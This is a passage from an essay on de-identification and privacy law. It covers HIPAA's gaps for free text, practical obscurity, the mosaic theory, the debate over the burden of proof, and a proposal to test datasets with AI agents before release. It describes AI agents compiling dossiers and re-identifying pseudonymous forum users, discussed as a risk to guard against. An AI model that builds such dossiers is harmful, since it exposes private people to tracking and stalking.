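Free text is harder to fit into such a list. Suppose a doctor's note contains no name, date or address but describes an electrician who burned a hand while restoring a valve radio for the local museum. That description might fall under the last item on the list, which covers any other unique identifying characteristic, but software that looks for phone numbers and dates would not detect it. The rule also binds only healthcare providers, insurers and certain companies that work with them, so it does not apply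 if the electrician tells the same story on a forum.

US courts have sometimes protected the practical obscurity of public information. In 1989 the Supreme Court allowed the FBI to withhold its summary of a man's criminal record from journalists, although many of the individual entries were available at courthouses and police stations. The justices saw a large difference between facts scattered across the country and a single file that combined them. An agent that writes a dossier combines scattered facts into such a file.

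Paleka and colleagues also cite the mosaic theory, under which collecting many individually observable facts about someone can amount to a search under the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which generally requires police to get a warrant for a week or more of a person's phone location records.

Both doctrines restrict government more than private attackers. The 1989 case concerned what an agency has to release, and the Fourth Amendment limits what the state may search. Neither would have stopped The Pillar, a private news site, from using commercial location data to track a priest's phone. Other laws, such as those against stalking, may apply to how someone uses a dossier, but usually only once it exists.

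### Who has to prove that data are safe

Narayanan and Shmatikov would put the burden of proof on data holders, because attacks only get better and designers tend to underestimate how much outside information is available. The absence of a known attack is therefore little evidence that data will stay safe. The two researchers cite encrypted databases and machine-learning systems that were meant to protect privacy but had no provable guarantee, and that attackers broke with the help of public records.

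Critics such as Barth-Jones and El Emam reply that good de-identification has a better record than the famous attacks suggest, and that exaggerated fears deprive medical research of useful data. The law professor Jane Yakowitz made the broadest version of this case in *Tragedy of the Data Commons* (2011), arguing that anonymised research data bring large benefits at very little risk. She proposed protecting publishers who follow basic precautions and punishing people who re-identify others.

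The harm from releasing too much data is easier to see than the harm from releasing too little. Newspapers could interview a victim of the AOL release, for example, but nobody can identify the patient whom an abandoned study would have helped. However, too much caution is easier to correct, because a publisher can release more data later but cannot take back what it has already released.

The critics are largely right about tables with a limited number of coarse columns, which is where their best evidence comes from. Demanding strict proof would block many useful releases whose risk is small. But a low success rate for attacks on coarsened hospital tables is very weak evidence about interviews or chat logs, where the details that identify people also make the text worth reading. Publishers of such text should at least have to produce evidence that the risk is small.

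Lermen and colleagues suggest testing whether AI agents can identify people in a dataset before releasing it, since a release can't be undone. This is less demanding than a proof, and at a few dollars per person it is affordable for many datasets. If the agents identify people, the publisher can remove those records or share the data only under contract. If they identify no one, the data may still be vulnerable to a better agent or a new public source, so the result supports a release only while the test resembles what an attacker could do.

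Forum posts are published one at a time, so there is no comparable moment of release. Copperfinch's posts accumulated over several years, and the risk came from their combination. An agent, perhaps using a model on a home computer, could try to identify Copperfinch from the whole history, and Copperfinch could then delete the most revealing posts. The platform could run the same test for all its users and warn those at risk, but it would have to profile every one of them.
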